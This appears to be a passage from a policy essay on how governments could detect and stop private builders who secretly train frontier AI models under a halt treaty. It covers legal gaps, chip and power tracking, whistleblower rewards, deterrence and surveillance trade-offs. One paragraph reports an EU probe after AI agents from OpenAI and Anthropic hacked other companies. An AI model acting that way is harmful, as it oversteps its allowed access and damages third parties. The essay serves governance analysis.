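The position in Europe is less clear. The EU's AI Act has rules for anyone who places a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, on the European market. The strictest rules normally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, considers it an open question whether the Act also covers a model that never leaves its developer. He points out that the Act covers AI systems "put into service" for the developer's own use in the Union, which could include a tool built on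 an unreleased model. But Article 2(6) exempts models and systems made and used solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before anyone sells or uses the result.

Pistillo suggests that the Act applies once a developer starts using a model internally, unless the only purpose is scientific research. If he is right, the Act doesn't cover training, which is the natural time to stop a dangerous project.

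The EU is looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked other companies. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls this the first test of how the rules will be enforced. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers what happened, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. If companies with millions of customers can argue that their testing is exempt, a private builder with no customers would have a stronger case.

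| Law | Size of training run | Duties of a builder with no revenue who releases nothing | Maximum fine for that builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for the strictest rules | Probably none during training, disputed afterwards | €15 million, if the Act applies |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Report serious incidents, don't mislead anyone about catastrophic risks, don't punish safety staff who report them | None |
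| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | Report serious incidents, don't mislead anyone about catastrophic risks | None |

Neither of the American laws lets officials forbid a training run because it looks dangerous. The European Commission can keep a model off the market, but that wouldn't deter someone who doesn't want to sell it. Ordinary criminal law would apply if the model hurt people, but by then the model would already exist.

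### Tracking the chips

Under a halt agreement, inspectors would have to make sure that monitored data centers did no forbidden work, that new chips went only to those data centers, and that no large group of older chips stayed hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden chips is the hardest of these jobs and gets harder as fewer chips are needed for a violation.

New chips are the easiest to control because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building. If that failed, governments could stop production. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't realistic at present because it would be too large and complicated.

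Older chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and the others belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably have ordinary owners who would declare them if the law required it, but a private builder would need only 9,400 chips, about 1% of that million, to repeat Grok 4's training over three years.

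*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. One reason is that several small data centers may be able to work together on a single training run, so finding no large building doesn't prove that nobody is training a large model.

### Power use

Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. Researchers estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centers in the world drew more than that, though they thought this was probably an undercount. Even if there were several times as many, an international inspectorate could visit them all.

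Satellites can help find data centers of this size, mainly because their cooling equipment is unusual for such small buildings. In one test, software that examined satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But *How to Catch a GPU* warns that a determined builder might be able to hide 10,000 chips, or possibly 100,000.

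Secretly repeating Grok 4's training over three years would draw about 12 megawatts, just above the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. A training run at the draft treaty's limit would be far below that size, since about 130 H100s could finish it in a year.

Electricity records might reveal these smaller sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that even sixteen H100s with their cooling use about as much power as 20 American homes. They also use it day and night, while most businesses need much less when they are closed. Among 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly steady load. If the same share held for all 492,000 such buildings in a model of the American building stock, inspectors would have about 3,700 to visit. The model itself suggests fewer than ten, and inspectors could manage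 either number.

Some sites wouldn't stand out in the records, and inspectors would have to check many more buildings to find them. Parshall estimates that in many cases this would take around 30,000 visits, about as many as American workplace safety inspectors make each year.

Power companies already do similar work. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia stole about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at up to 4,000 sites that each used roughly as much power as sixteen H100s. The power company, BC Hydro, compared the electricity it sent into each part of the network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80 percent. This is encouraging for inspectors, but hundreds of sites were probably still stealing power afterwards, and a treaty meant to prevent a superintelligence would have to do better. Parshall also leaves out sites that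 generate their own electricity.

### Hiring, money and talk

Chips and power are the only parts of an AI project with a large physical presence. Scher thinks this makes AI research harder to detect than a secret weapons program, so inspectors would also have to look for traces of the people and money involved.

Hiring leaves traces because few people have the right skills. If a dozen experienced researchers left their jobs and nobody could say where they now worked, investigators would have an obvious place to start, and people who had turned down offers could help them.

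Large payments are the easiest to trace. Even at legal prices, the 9,400 chips would cost around $290 million, and a founder might have to raise it by selling shares, which often requires public disclosure. Breaking the draft treaty would cost only about $2.2 million for the training run, or about $22 million with experiments, and a group that spent so little would be harder to tell from an ordinary small company.

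People could also reveal a private project. Scher notes that someone who continues the research for ideological reasons may publish the results or organize events, so investigators could learn a lot from public sources. That seems most likely for a movement that wants converts. A cult might keep its work quieter, but former members and worried relatives could still go to the police.

These clues are more useful together because any one of them could lead investigators to the project. Suppose chips, power, hiring, money and talk each have a 10 percent chance of exposing a project in a given year, and the chances are independent. The project's chance of exposure is then 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent, in one year and 1 − 0.9^15, or about 79 percent, over three years. The 10 percent is only an illustration, and the chances wouldn't be independent, because a careful builder would probably be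 careful about everything.

### How a private builder differs from a state

Much of the research on verification assumes that the violator is a government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explicitly treats well-resourced states as the main threat. A state can refuse to let inspectors in, close its airspace, tell its power company to keep quiet, and use its secret services to look for informers.

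A private builder usually has none of these advantages. Their bank, power company, landlord and staff are subject to a government that has promised to find projects like theirs. Police can get a search warrant without negotiating with anyone. The papers' conclusions about detection are therefore probably too pessimistic for a private project in a country that takes the treaty seriously.

The police would have to want to look, though. A billionaire may have friends in government, and a country that depends on one person's companies might be slow to investigate them. Other countries would then need some way to insist on an inspection.

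A government outside the treaty could offer the builder much more protection. It could let the builder work openly, supply electricity and refuse to extradite anyone. Other countries could still watch the site by satellite, but their police couldn't search the buildings. The main remaining obstacle would be getting chips, because treaty members would not sell them to such a country.

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to persuade nearly every state to join. For those that refuse, they propose sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt the project. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that no government would want a superintelligence if it understood that the machine would kill everyone. They accept that some leaders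 may not believe this, and say treaty members might then have to use military force. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent.

Their argument about self-interest works best if leaders agree that a superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal. A ruler who thought the risk was 5 percent might accept a billionaire's money and hope to share the benefits. Threats could still persuade that ruler to refuse, since a small country could lose much more than a billionaire could offer. But a country with nuclear weapons would be far harder to threaten, and attacking it could cause the kind of disaster the treaty is meant to prevent.

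### When threats work

A rational person breaks a rule only if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss. If *p* is the chance of being caught, *S* is how bad the punishment would be for that person, and *G* is how much they would gain by getting away with it, they will cheat only if

*p* × *S* < (1 − *p*) × *G*.

Rearranging this shows that the threat works when *p* is greater than *G* ÷ (*G* + *S*).

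| How the builder compares gain and punishment | Chance of being caught needed to deter them |
|---|---|
| Punishment is 10 times as bad as the gain is good | More than 9% |
| They are equal | More than 50% |
| Gain is 10 times as good as the punishment is bad | More than 91% |
| Gain is 1,000 times as good as the punishment is bad | More than 99.9% |

Most billionaires would probably be near the top of the table. They have a fortune, a reputation and a comfortable life to lose, and a secret project couldn't bring them the profits or public recognition they might want from AI. Even a fairly small chance of prison could deter them.

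*S* could be close to zero for a believer. Someone who thinks a machine successor would be the best thing that ever happened, or that the world must end before a better one can begin, may value success more than anything a court could take away. A cult leader might even welcome martyrdom. If someone would happily go to prison for the cause, even a high chance of being caught is unlikely to deter them.

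Even a billionaire would have little to lose if he were dying and hoped a superintelligence would cure him. The same would be true if he were convinced that a rival was already cheating, because obeying the treaty wouldn't make him feel safe. The formula also depends on the builder's own estimate of *p*, and people who made fortunes by ignoring warnings may be too confident that they won't be caught.

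Making the project less likely to succeed can also deter some people whom punishment alone wouldn't. If the project has only a one in ten chance of success, the expected gain from escaping is *G* ÷ 10. Someone who values success ten times as much as they fear punishment would then be deterred by a 50 percent chance of being caught, rather than the 91 percent needed if success were certain.

This is one reason why denying people chips matters more than threatening them. The other is that some people can't be deterred. Aum's fear of the police, for example, never made it give up its weapons. But even a fanatic can't train a large model without hardware.

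The threat of punishment would still help deter the people around the believer. A chip dealer, landlord or electrician who only wants to be paid has no reason to risk prison for someone else's beliefs. If enough of them refuse, the believer can't make much progress.

### Finding a hidden project

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to enforce a ban on AI research. Eight deal with secret projects, twelve with known AI companies and researchers, and five with monitored chips. The other three would keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. The eight for secret projects matter most here, because a private builder under a ban would be unlikely to register with the inspectors.

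- Governments could reward whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.
- Financial investigators could look for payments that suggest someone is renting chips or hiring researchers.
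- Inspectors could interview researchers and ask whether they had done banned work. The treaty against chemical weapons already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. To prevent misconduct, officials from the researcher's own country might oversee the interview.
- Investigators could search buildings and computers under a warrant. An international judge might have to approve it, so that a government could neither protect its friends nor let foreign officials search wherever they liked. Research tends to leave notes and records, which would help to show what had been going on.
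- Undercover officers could offer to buy or rent chips for a secret project, as well as posing as recruiters for one.

Scher thinks that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the most effective methods. Rewards for whistleblowers look especially promising for private projects. A share of the penalties might be worth little if a cult had already spent all its money, so governments would have to promise a fixed sum. Ten million dollars would be a small price for stopping a dangerous project, and more than most of its staff could expect to earn in their lives. It could tempt a supplier or someone with doubts, though perhaps not a devoted member.

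Other mechanisms are less convincing. Scher includes lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Suppose 20 of 20,000 researchers were working on secret projects, and a test was 90 percent accurate for both the guilty and the innocent. It would correctly flag 18 of the 20, but also 1,998 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be guilty. Any method of screening a large group for a rare crime has this problem, so investigators would need better evidence before treating anyone as a suspect.

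The treaty against chemical weapons also shows that a legal power to inspect may not be enough. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member can't refuse, but no country has ever used this right.

Once investigators find a private project in a country that supports the ban, stopping it should be fairly simple. Police can cut the power, seize the chips and arrest the people in charge. The difficulty is doing this before training finishes, because after that the builder may already have sent copies of the weights elsewhere. A project found after three years could still be stopped in time if it needed four years to train, but perhaps not if it needed only two.

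### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers how far governments might have to go if a technology let small groups destroy civilization. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most inventions so far have done more good than harm, and some have been dangerous but survivable. A black ball is a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invented it.

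His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a large organization can produce. Suppose physicists had discovered how to cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never try it, but a few would, and they could destroy cities faster than anyone could rebuild them.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, police can't reliably prevent crimes that a small group plans in secret, countries can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even if doing so badly harmed them. He calls this the "semi-anarchic default condition".

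If the danger came from individuals or small groups, police would have to stop nearly every attempt before it succeeded. Bostrom imagines an extreme version where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, computers check the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He argues that such a system might be the only protection against some kinds of black ball, and that this is a reason to be able to create one. He doesn't recommend setting it up now, and he recognizes that a government could use it for oppression.

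Whether the argument applies to AI depends on how cheap it becomes to build a dangerous system. Training a frontier model still takes thousands of specialized chips from a handful of factories, so a frontier model resembles a real nuclear weapon more than the imaginary one. Governments can control the chips without watching everybody, much as they control enriched uranium. If better algorithms let someone train a superintelligence on a home computer, controlling chips would no longer work and the case for watching people would be much stronger.

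This gives people who care about privacy a reason to support an early halt, because limiting chips and research now might avoid the need for far more intrusive surveillance later. But the research limits would also restrict what people may study and publish. Someone who doubts that a superintelligence is close, or that it would be uncontrollable, may reasonably think a halt is not worth that loss of freedom.

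### Objections to surveillance

How much a halt would interfere with civil liberties depends a lot on whom inspectors watch. Household electricity records, for example, can reveal when people are at home. But Parshall thinks even sixteen hidden H100s are very unlikely to be in a house because of the power and cooling they need, so inspectors could concentrate on commercial buildings, which also have less protection under American search law.

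AI researchers would lose much more privacy. Scher's list includes software that monitors their work computers, offices where they can't use personal devices, and official review of their papers before publication. He replies partly that inspectors could automate much of this, so that a human would see a researcher's work only if a computer found a possible violation. Employees of intelligence agencies already accept similar restrictions, but they knew about them when they took the job. Most AI researchers didn't choose a secret profession, and many would have to accept the new rules or leave their field.

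Governments could also abuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, as Scher warns. An official who wanted to search a newspaper's office, for example, could claim to be looking for illegal chips. Requiring an independent judge to approve searches would help in countries where judges really are independent. It would do little in a dictatorship, where the government can already search newspapers without using an AI treaty as an excuse.

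Secret intelligence work is harder to supervise than a search with a warrant. Rewarding whistleblowers is much less intrusive because it doesn't require spying on the general public, but officials would need to check for false reports from people who wanted the money or had a grudge.

A more basic objection is that a halt could give too much power to the people who enforce it. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead the governing council, and officials would know where nearly all the world's AI chips were. If either government secretly broke the rules, it could have the only advanced AI in the world. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government created to prevent catastrophes could itself become a catastrophe, because if it turned totalitarian and had no foreign rivals, it might last for a very long time.

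Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the current race creates more. Without a halt, the first company or country to build a superintelligence might gain enormous power, if it could control the machine. The treaty wouldn't create a world government. The United States and China would have to follow the same limits as everyone else, and would inspect each other.

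That answer is fairly convincing while the two countries distrust each other and both allow inspections. It would be much weaker if one of them dominated the council, or if they agreed to share a secret project. It is also more convincing for controls on chips than for surveillance of people, because a government learns very little about its critics from a register of large computers but could use a system that reads researchers' messages to spy on anyone.
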